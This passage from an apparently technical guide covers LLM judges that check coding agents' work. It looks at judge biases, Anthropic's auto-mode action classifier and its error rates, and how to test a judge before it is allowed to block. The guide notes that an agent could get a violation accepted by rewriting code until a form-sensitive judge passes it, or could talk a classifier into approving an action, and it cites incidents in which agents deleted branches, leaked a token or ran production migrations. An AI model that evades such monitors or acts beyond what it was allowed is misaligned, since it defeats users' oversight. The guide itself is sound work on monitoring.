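Comments can help a judge understand code, but they can also mislead it. When Jiang and colleagues removed all comments from the programs, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, though Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 78.0% to 79.3%. Those comments had not been written to influence a judge. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Moon and colleagues in which redundant additions swayed judges without changing what the code did. It is therefore reasonable to leave comments in but tell the judge not to treat them as evidence,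 as the improved prompt does.

Judges can also change their verdicts when code changes only in form. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and rewrote them without changing their behavior, for example by renaming a variable to `var`, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or adding a statement with no effect. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't have the original functions judged a second time.

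GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo also judged a version of each function with a small bug, and each model rejected at least 88% of these. This suggests that GPT-4-turbo could often tell a real fault from a harmless change. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5-turbo, because it also rejected about half of the harmless rewrites.

If the judge reacts to form, an agent that tries again after a rejection could get a violation accepted by making a small rewrite that leaves the error handling the same. Crupi and colleagues tested only the opposite case, where a rewrite made the judge reject acceptable code.

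### Preference for a model's own code

The evidence is mostly reassuring about whether Claude will be too lenient with code by Claude. Crupi and colleagues compared each model's verdicts on its own code with its verdicts on code by the other models. Only GPT-4-turbo showed a statistically significant preference for its own code, and the effect was negligible. Zhao and colleagues found that telling the judge that its own model family had written a program also had little effect on its judgments on code generation tasks.

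The judges seemed to be stricter with human code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods, all of which were correct, compared with 28% of all correct Java methods. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human code covers every problem, while the correct model-written code covers only problems that at least one model could solve. Those problems were probably also easier to judge.

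A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the code, even when the judge shows no favoritism. Jiang and colleagues found that the ranking of judges changed with the model that had written the code. A judge's old error rates may therefore no longer apply after a developer switches to a different coding agent.

### Different verdicts on the same code

A model normally picks each word partly at random, so an identical request can lead to a different verdict. Zhao and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the same prompt and measured how often the two verdicts matched:

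| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 85% | 93% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59% | 66% | 50% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeated verdicts on unit tests matched about half the time, as often as random guesses between two options would. All three judges were most consistent on code repair. The GPT model and Qwen3-4B were generally less consistent on hard pairs than on easy ones.

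Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is right. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's two verdicts on code generation matched 59% of the time without the note about a confident tone and 86% of the time with it, because the judge was following the note.

Disagreement between repeated verdicts is more informative than agreement, since it suggests that the case is borderline for the judge. A hook could ask for a second verdict after each rejection and treat a disagreement as "cannot tell". If rejections are rare, this adds few model calls. It won't remove false rejections that the judge repeats, such as those based on a misreading of the rule.

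### Rejecting correct code for invented faults

Many false rejections come with a specific but untrue complaint. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of these rejections from each of their eight models. In 33% of the sampled rejections, the complaint was about code that wasn't there or about something missing that the function contained. In another 19%, the complaint was based on a misreading of what a statement did.

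The quotation check in the improved hook can catch criticism of code that isn't there, but not a false claim that something is missing.

*CodeJudgeBench* can't measure a general tendency to find fault, because its judges must always choose one of two programs. Jin and Chen could measure it because they asked about each program separately, using more than 700 tasks that each had a correct program and a faulty one. As the previous section described, asking for explanations and fixes usually raised false rejections and reduced misses. A single accuracy score is not enough to show this trade-off, because it can stay almost the same while one kind of error replaces another. Crupi and colleagues found that changing the prompt made little difference to overall agreement with the tests, but the kinds of error may still have changed.

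*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) calls this tendency over-correction and attributes it to the model treating a request to explain and fix the code as a sign that the code has a defect. The model then looks for a defect and may report a nonexistent one if the code is correct.

The paper proposes a two-stage prompt to counter this. The model first lists what the code must do, including any special cases and constraints, then checks the code against each item and bases its verdict on the result. According to the paper, this reduces over-correction because the model focuses on the requirements instead of style or minor details.

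The developer of a hook can write this list in advance, since the rule is the same every time. For swallowed exceptions, the judge could answer three questions in order:

1. Can the new code catch an error?
2. Does it carry on without raising the error again?
3. Would the caller then mistake the failure for a normal result?

A rejection would require three yes answers, with none of the developer's exceptions applying. This adapts the method, so the developer should compare it with the existing prompt on saved edits.

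Jin and Chen propose a different safeguard that uses the model's suggested fix as evidence. When the model rejects a program and writes a corrected version, a filter runs tests on both. If the original passes, the rejection was probably wrong. The filter is useful where good tests exist, but an edit that needs a judge often has no test covering it. The method also requires the judge to write a fix, which makes false rejections more likely.

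### When the judge has nothing to go on

One way to make a judge more careful is to split its work among several agents. Aly and colleagues tested MARCH, a published system of this kind, on code. For each program, the first agent forms an opinion about whether it is correct. The second turns that opinion into a list of claims, and the third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The judge then picks the program with more confirmed claims.

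The system ran without technical errors but chose the correct program in only 20.7% of the *CodeJudgeBench* comparisons, while the same models got 73.4% right when asked directly. The main reason was that the system rated the two programs as equally good in 78% to 95% of comparisons across the experiments.

Aly and colleagues found the cause with two measurements that don't require anyone to know which program is correct. Both use records that the system already keeps:

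- The system asked the same questions about both programs in 76.6% of comparisons, so the answers couldn't separate them.
- The checker agreed with 80.7% of the claims it received. It had no evidence apart from the problem and the program itself, so it tended to reread the program and agree.

The researchers conclude that a judge's evidence must be independent of the work under review and must differ between good and bad work. Systems like MARCH usually check an answer against documents, which automatically meet the second condition, but code often comes with no such evidence.

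The paper proposes withholding a verdict when the questions about both programs are identical. The system can do this before running the checker, so it needs no extra model calls. With this rule, the system answered about half of the comparisons and got 36.9% of those right. The 76.6% above must come from a different selection, because otherwise identical questions would have ruled out more than half of the comparisons. The rule improved the results, but asking one model directly was still far better, so the result does not support putting a team of agents in a hook.

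The two conditions are more useful than the system itself. For example, if the judge receives the helper `load_items` without its callers, its input is the same whether the caller needs the data or can do without it. A developer can look for such gaps by writing two cases that should get opposite verdicts and comparing what the judge would receive. If the inputs are identical, the script needs to send more code.

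The script can also return "cannot tell" without running the judge model, for example when an edit changes a shared helper and the search finds no calling code. This is safer than relying on the model to detect that context is missing.

The share of claims that the checker confirmed is harder to apply to coding-agent hooks. One program in each benchmark pair was faulty, so frequent agreement was a warning sign. But most of an agent's edits are acceptable, and a good judge should accept nearly all of them.

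### What carries over to a hook

These benchmarks probably make finding faults look harder than it is for a hook's judge. Deciding whether a program is correct requires considering every way it might fail, but a hook's judge knows what kind of fault to look for and often needs to examine only a few lines. The bugs in *CodeJudgeBench* are also subtle mistakes by strong models on contest problems, while a handler that returns an empty list is usually easy to find.

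In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini was far better at checking a list of files than at deciding whether the agent had done everything the user asked, which fits this view. But those two questions differ in several ways, and none of the studies measures how much a judge improves when it checks only one stated rule.

In other respects, judging code in a hook is harder. Tests can show whether a contest solution works, but only the developer can decide whether an empty product panel is acceptable. The research also rarely covers changes to existing code. Only five of the 42 studies in He and colleagues' review had models judge patches.

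The biggest difference is the base rate. Half the programs in Jin and Chen's data were faulty, so about 79% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejections on one set of short functions were right, even though it wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. With the same error rates on 500 edits with five violations, only about 4% of its rejections would be right.

A judge with one clear rule should make fewer false rejections than that. But even if it blocked only 1% of acceptable edits, about half its rejections would be wrong. Most benchmark scores are too coarse to show whether a judge's false rejection rate is that low. Anthropic's error rates for the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions are a closer guide, because that classifier judges one action at a time.

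## A measured example: the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls this model the classifier and has published its error rates. Like a judge hook, it judges actions while the agent works, and most of the actions it checks are harmless.

Unlike a hook for code quality, the classifier checks for actions that are dangerous or that the user didn't authorize, such as deleting a shared branch. It also runs on a mid-sized model instead of a small one. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, the classifier skipped edits to files inside the project, so it would not have checked the faulty handler in `fetch_orders`.

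Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Over time, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes agents that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve.

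At least one developer had already built something similar as a hook. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. The prototype sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically, and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou shelved it when auto mode came out.

### Fixed rules, a quick filter, then reasoning

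Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any commands the user has chosen to always allow. It ignores user rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then allows edits inside the project, because the developer can review them in version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

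The first stage is a filter that outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is no, the action goes ahead. If it is yes, the model gets the same input again with a final instruction to reason carefully, and the second verdict decides. Since only the last instruction differs, the provider has already cached nearly all of the second prompt, which makes the extra call cheaper.

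Both stages use the same rules, which at launch included more than twenty default reasons to block, in groups such as destroying data and bypassing review. The prompt also lists exceptions and describes which repositories and services the user trusts. It instructs the model to judge an action by its real effect, not by how the command is worded.

Anthropic has since divided the blocking rules into hard and soft rules. Nothing the user writes can override a hard rule, such as the built-in one against sending private data outside. A listed exception overrides a soft rule, as does a user message that specifically describes the action. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

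### Actions without the agent's explanations

At launch, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's own messages so the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removed tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions in them.

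Anthropic tested two other inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on a set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this is because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Showing only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

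The chosen design withholds useful context from the classifier. If the agent looks up a job on a cluster and cancels it, the classifier can't tell whether the job's number came from the search or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since restored some context. According to its current documentation, the classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any. Developers can also add context through the `classifierContext` field of a `PostToolUse` hook.

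### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real overeager actions, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions | 10,000 | False rejections | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

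The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false rejections but adds misses. Judging by the percentages, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged, along with about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged data leaks.

This is a good trade when nearly all actions are harmless. In the earlier example of 500 edits with five violations, a judge with the first stage's error rates would make about 42 false rejections and catch 4.7 of the violations on average. A judge with the two stages' combined error rates would make about two false rejections and catch 4.2. Precision would rise from 10% to 68%.

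The 17% is far less certain than the 0.4%, because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through. If the true miss rate were 9%, a sample of 52 would contain nine or more misses about 4% of the time. If it were 30%, the sample would contain nine or fewer about 3% of the time. So any true rate between roughly 9% and 30% is reasonably compatible with the result.

Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set is missing dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, which probably makes the 6.6% somewhat optimistic.

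Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 ordinary actions used to measure the false-rejection rate include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among the actions the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For instance, it flagged the force-push as risky but treated "Clean up the PR" as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every wording it tried made the classifier worse overall.

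### The comparison with human reviewers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic compared the classifier with people before making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the study, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

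The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Using both in sequence would have helped very little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped the other 110.

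This is strong evidence that people who have to approve one request after another stop reading them, but weaker evidence about how good the classifier is. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the test probably contained few of the cases of unclear consent that cause most of the classifier's misses. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier wrongly blocked commands.

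The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Newer models and figures

The launch figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's documentation. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeated the 0.4% and 17% figures and described the classifier as one layer of defense inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. The August announcement includes several newer results, but none are for the 52 overeager actions, so they don't show whether the 17% has improved.

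The most useful newer result comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the first round of tests, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are more malicious than what an agent does unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

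Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted instructions, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. Willison would like more independent confirmation of these results.

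The number of denials doesn't show how many were correct. The software company Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong denial.

### AmPermBench: an independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the classifier on requests that only partly specify what the user wants. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a cluster, restarting services, and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the request is, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerns a test or production system. For each prompt, a fixed policy determines which items the agent may touch.

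The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode in isolated containers with simulated tools. They then checked every action that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions | Misses | Safe actions | False rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| The 160 the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits it skipped | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

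The third row results from the design, not from bad judgment. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project, and the agent sometimes edited these files when it couldn't find the expected command. Claude Code allowed the edits without sending them to the classifier. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent wasn't trying to avoid the check. Anthropic argues that developers can review edits in version control, which works for source code but not for a file whose contents take effect at once.

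The second row is more worrying for anyone relying on a judge, because the classifier had a chance to stop those actions. When the request concerned a production system, auto mode as a whole became stricter, with misses falling from 88.1% to 74.7% and false rejections rising from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

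These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. In their benchmark, they deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, often with nearly identical names. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it often can't determine who owns a job. Some of the false rejections may also be decisions Anthropic intended. Ji and colleagues treat "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" as permission to cancel that job, while Anthropic instructs the classifier in its prompt to read vague requests conservatively.

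The study is also limited because it ran each prompt once, with one model, on artificial tasks. Claude Opus labeled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. The results describe auto mode as it was in April 2026, before the change of model and the added context. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply. According to its current documentation, edits inside the project are still exempt from review, except those to protected paths.

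A judge can also miss a danger because a command's text doesn't reveal everything the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One was supposed to deploy a project but also overwrote a source file, and the other was supposed to update a database but also dropped three tables. The paper's own system uses a sandbox to find out what a command changes and gives the approving model a short report. In both cases, the report contained enough evidence to block the command. The model's median response time was 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it, and the sandbox added 0.5 to 1.5 seconds per command.

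### What a small hook can borrow

The two-stage design is easy to copy. In outline, with `ask` standing for a call to the judge:

```python
verdict = ask(prompt + "If in doubt, REJECT. Answer with one word.")
if verdict != "ACCEPT":
    verdict = ask(prompt + "Go through each exception, then decide.")
```

The agent waits for the slow call only when the quick one flags an action. At Anthropic's launch rates, that would be about one harmless edit in twelve. The first call has to be strict because the second never checks what the first approves, which is also why a fixed filter in front of a judge has to be broad. The developer should also measure the misses after each stage, since careful reasoning led Anthropic's classifier to reverse some correct rejections. Cached input will save less in a hook than it does for Anthropic's classifier, because a hook's prompt is usually much shorter than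 the record of a session.

Anthropic's experience with consent matters most for a hook that checks whether an edit goes beyond the user's request. The judge in such a hook could make the classifier's typical mistake by accepting a restructured module because the user asked for a bug fix nearby. Its prompt should state that a request covers only what the user named. The judge could also quote the user's words that cover the change, though none of these sources reports a test of that.

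A small model may not be able to answer this kind of question well. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether models can tell permitted from forbidden versions of the same operation. In one set of 24 pairs, Qwen3.5-27B judged both versions correctly in 23, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 4.

The rule about exceptions avoids this difficulty, because an edit that swallows an error breaks the rule whatever the user said about the task. That should make it easier to judge than an agent's permissions. But Anthropic's error rates don't carry over in either direction, because they come from a larger model answering a different question, with a prompt that Anthropic tuned on real incidents.

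A quality hook can't copy the classifier's restricted view completely either. A judge that checks whether the tests passed, for example, needs tool results.

A developer who uses auto mode may not need a separate judge for rules about commands. The classifier reads CLAUDE.md, so a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier. The rule about swallowed exceptions still needs its own hook, because the classifier doesn't review ordinary edits inside the project.

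## Testing a judge before it is allowed to block

A hook's developer has to measure its error rate on the agent's own edits, because neither benchmark scores nor Anthropic's figures show it. The ranking of models also changes between benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the example hook, came 15th on one benchmark and sixth on another.

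The procedure has eight steps:

1. Collect real edits from past sessions.
2. Label each edit as acceptable or as a violation, with a second person for the borderline cases.
3. Set part of the labelled edits aside.
4. Run the judge on the rest without letting it block anything.
5. Count the false rejections and the misses separately.
6. Revise the prompt or the input, then repeat steps 4 and 5.
7. Test the finished judge on the edits set aside.
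8. Let the judge block if its error rates are acceptable.

### Collecting and labelling edits

The edits should come from the agent's session records because the developer may already have fixed the violations in the finished code. Each saved case must include everything the judge would have seen, such as the whole file after the edit.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases based on real failures, and including cases where the behavior should not occur. That is enough to find obvious faults in a prompt. For a judge that people will rely on, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide, recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples per type of failure. The developer can use 10% to 20% of them as examples in the prompt, and splits the rest equally between revising the judge and the final test. Each half should ideally contain 30 to 50 violations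 and 30 to 50 acceptable cases.

If 5% of edits break the rule, a developer has to label about 1,000 random edits to find 50 violations. It is quicker to search old sessions for suspicious handlers or to write some violations by hand. The judge's own rejections are a poor source because they leave out every violation the judge missed.

A test set with extra violations is fine for measuring the miss rate and the false-rejection rate, but not precision, which depends on how common violations are in practice. The developer therefore also needs a random sample to estimate that base rate.

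Two people should label the borderline cases independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. *The As-If Machine* (2026) gives a good example of this, although its judge classified survey answers, not code. Two raters labelled 20 answers at a time, discussed every disagreement and revised their instructions. After three rounds, they stopped changing the instructions and labelled 200 new answers without discussing them.

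For the exceptions rule, the two people might disagree about a handler that returns yesterday's orders when the server is down. The developer then has to decide whether that counts as swallowing the error and add the decision to the judge's prompt. These disagreements are common even among careful raters. Three people labelled 600 items for *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark about writing code checkers, and disagreed on 57 of them.

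Edits from one session often resemble each other, because the agent may write the same handler several times. The developer should therefore assign whole sessions to one part or the other. Otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of edits that guided the revisions.

### A trial run that only keeps a log

The judge can run on saved edits first and then on live sessions, where slow replies and missing context also show up. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this kind of trial for Amazon's agent controls. A policy in that mode evaluates every request and records its decision but never affects the outcome. AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of real traffic before choosing a threshold.

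The example hook needs only a few extra lines, placed directly after the script reads the judge's verdict:

```python
TRIAL = True

record = {"event": event, "file": after, "verdict": verdict}
log_path = Path.home() / "judge_log.jsonl"
with log_path.open("a", encoding="utf-8") as log:
    log.write(json.dumps(record) + "\n")
if TRIAL:
    sys.exit(0)
```

The developer also has to remove `"onFailure": "block"` during the trial, or a crash will still stop an edit. Running the hook in the background with `"async": true` would prevent blocking too, but the edit might then reach the file before the script has read the old version.

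The log includes acceptances because any violations the judge missed are among them. The developer should label every rejection and a random sample of the acceptances. The developer should score a "cannot tell" by what the hook would do with it. If the hook would let the edit through, a "cannot tell" on a violation is a miss.

AWS separately counts the requests where a policy would have changed the decision. The same count is useful for a judge, because rejecting an edit that the linter already blocks adds nothing.

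### Counting errors in 400 edits

Suppose the final test has 400 randomly chosen edits, of which 20 break the exceptions rule. The judge catches 85% of the violations and wrongly rejects 5% of the acceptable edits:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks the rule | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 19 | 361 | 380 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

Only 17 of the 36 rejections are right, so the judge's precision is 47%.

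Overall accuracy does not show this. The judge is right on 378 of the 400 edits (94.5%), but a hook that accepted every edit would be right on 380 (95%).

Reducing false rejections helps precision far more than catching the last three violations would. With no misses at all, precision would rise only to 51%. The next table keeps the catch rate at 85% and changes the false-rejection rate. The last column gives the chance that a session with 50 acceptable edits has at least one false rejection:

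| False-rejection rate | Wrong rejections in 400 edits | Precision | Chance of at least one in 50 acceptable edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 47% | 92% |
| 2% | 7.6 | 69% | 64% |
| 1% | 3.8 | 82% | 39% |

The last column is the chance that the judge rejects at least one of 50 good edits. At a 5% false-rejection rate, that is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. This assumes that errors are independent, but a judge that misreads one retry loop will probably misread the next one too, so false rejections should cluster in fewer sessions than the table implies.

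Precision also depends on how often the agent breaks the rule. If a better agent broke it in only 1% of edits, the original judge's precision would fall to 15%.

### How many edits are enough

A judge's perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that it is reliable. If the judge wrongly rejects none of 100 acceptable edits, its true false-rejection rate could still be near 3%, because a judge with that rate would approve all 100 about 5% of the time. By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 acceptable edits without a false rejection.

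*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reports 100% precision for a judge that decides whether a model has merged two versions of a file acceptably. The judge accepted none of 111 bad results, but by the same calculation, its true rate of accepting bad results could be as high as 2.7%.

The miss rate is usually less certain than the false-rejection rate, because violations are scarce. In the 400 edits, the judge missed 3 of 20 violations, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%. The false-rejection rate comes from the other 380 edits, and its interval is about 3% to 8%. Both intervals assume independent edits, so they would be too narrow if many of the edits came from the same few sessions.

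When two prompts are tested on the same edits, only the edits where their verdicts differ help show which prompt is better. Suppose the new prompt corrects six of the old prompt's verdicts but gets two wrong that the old prompt got right. If the prompts were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence of an improvement.

If one label in 100 is wrong, the developer can't measure a false-rejection rate of 1%. Rechecking the edits where judge and label disagree helps, but rechecking only those will make the judge look better than it is, because any label that changes will change to match the judge's verdict. To reduce this bias, the developer can mix in some edits where they agreed and hide the verdicts from whoever rechecks the labels.

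### Agreement corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa, which earlier sections used to compare judges with people, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, observed agreement is 94.5%. The judge rejects 9% of the edits and the developer rejects 5%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both reject 0.45% of the edits (9% × 5%) and both accept 86.45% (91% × 95%), so expected agreement is 86.9%. Kappa is then (0.945 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869), or 0.58. The hook that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, as it should, because it can't tell good edits from bad ones.

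However, kappa depends on the share of violations in the test set. If the set had equal numbers of violations and acceptable edits, the example judge would get a kappa of 0.80 instead of 0.58 with the same error rates. Kappa is useful for checking whether two people agree on what the rule means, but the developer needs the two error rates to decide whether a judge should block.

### Repeating identical requests

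Running the judge once per edit doesn't show whether its verdict is stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The median rate across pairs was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model exceeded 20% on eight pairs. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

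Yagubyan tested old models on answers deliberately chosen to be similar in quality, so most verdicts in a hook should be steadier, though verdicts on borderline edits may not be. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching off so that the software doesn't return a stored reply.

Running the judge three times on each of 100 edits still gives a sample of 100, not 300, for estimating the uncertainty in its error rates. The developer can average the results for each edit and read the edits whose verdict changes between runs. Those edits often point to an exception missing from the prompt.

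### Estimating how often the agent breaks the rule

A developer may also want to know whether the agent is improving, for instance after a change to the instruction file. The raw count of rejections is misleading here, because the judge rejected 36 of 400 edits (9%) when only 5% broke the rule.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for imperfect diagnostic tests, recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Let *v* be the true violation rate, *c* the share of violations the judge catches, *f* its false-rejection rate and *r* the share of all edits it rejects. Every rejection is either a caught violation or a false rejection:

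r = c·v + f·(1 − v)

Collecting the terms with *v* gives:

r = f + (c − f)·v

Solving for *v* gives the correction:

v = (r − f) / (c − f)

With the numbers from the example, v = (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.80, which gives back 5%.

The formula is useful for later edits that nobody has labelled. Suppose the judge, still in trial mode, rejects 52 of the next 400 edits. The formula gives a corrected violation rate of 10%. The number of rejections has risen by less than half, but the estimated number of violations has doubled, because the number of false rejections has hardly changed.

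If the judge rejects fewer edits than its false-rejection rate predicts, the corrected estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to study reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. For a hook, a clearly negative estimate is also a sign that the judge's error rates have changed.

The corrected figure needs an interval, and Lee and colleagues give one that accounts for uncertainty in both the new count and the labelled set. If the judge again rejects 36 of 400 new edits, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%. So with a few hundred edits, you can detect a large change in the agent's behavior but not a small one.

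The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new edits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when one set of labels is used for two models. The paper measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which equals *c* − *f* and is 0.80 in the example. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

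The formula divides by J, so when J is low, small errors in the estimates change the corrected result more. If the developer's estimate of *f* is one percentage point too low, the example's result rises from 5% to 6.2%. With a judge that caught only 35% of violations, the same error would raise it from 5% to 8.1%.

### Whether more judges help

Taking a majority vote looks like an easy way to reduce errors. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

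3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three judges each misjudge 10% of edits and their errors are independent, taking the majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8%. But if half of each judge's errors come from edits that mislead all three, such as a retry loop that looks like a swallowed error, and the rest are independent, the majority's error rate is about 5.8%.

Real models share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote scored 68%, below the judges' average of 71%.

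The correlation between the three judges' errors on the first set was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same with nine models from seven families that judged how two sentences were logically related. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 percentage points. On the first dataset, the judges were wrong 9% of the time even when all nine agreed.

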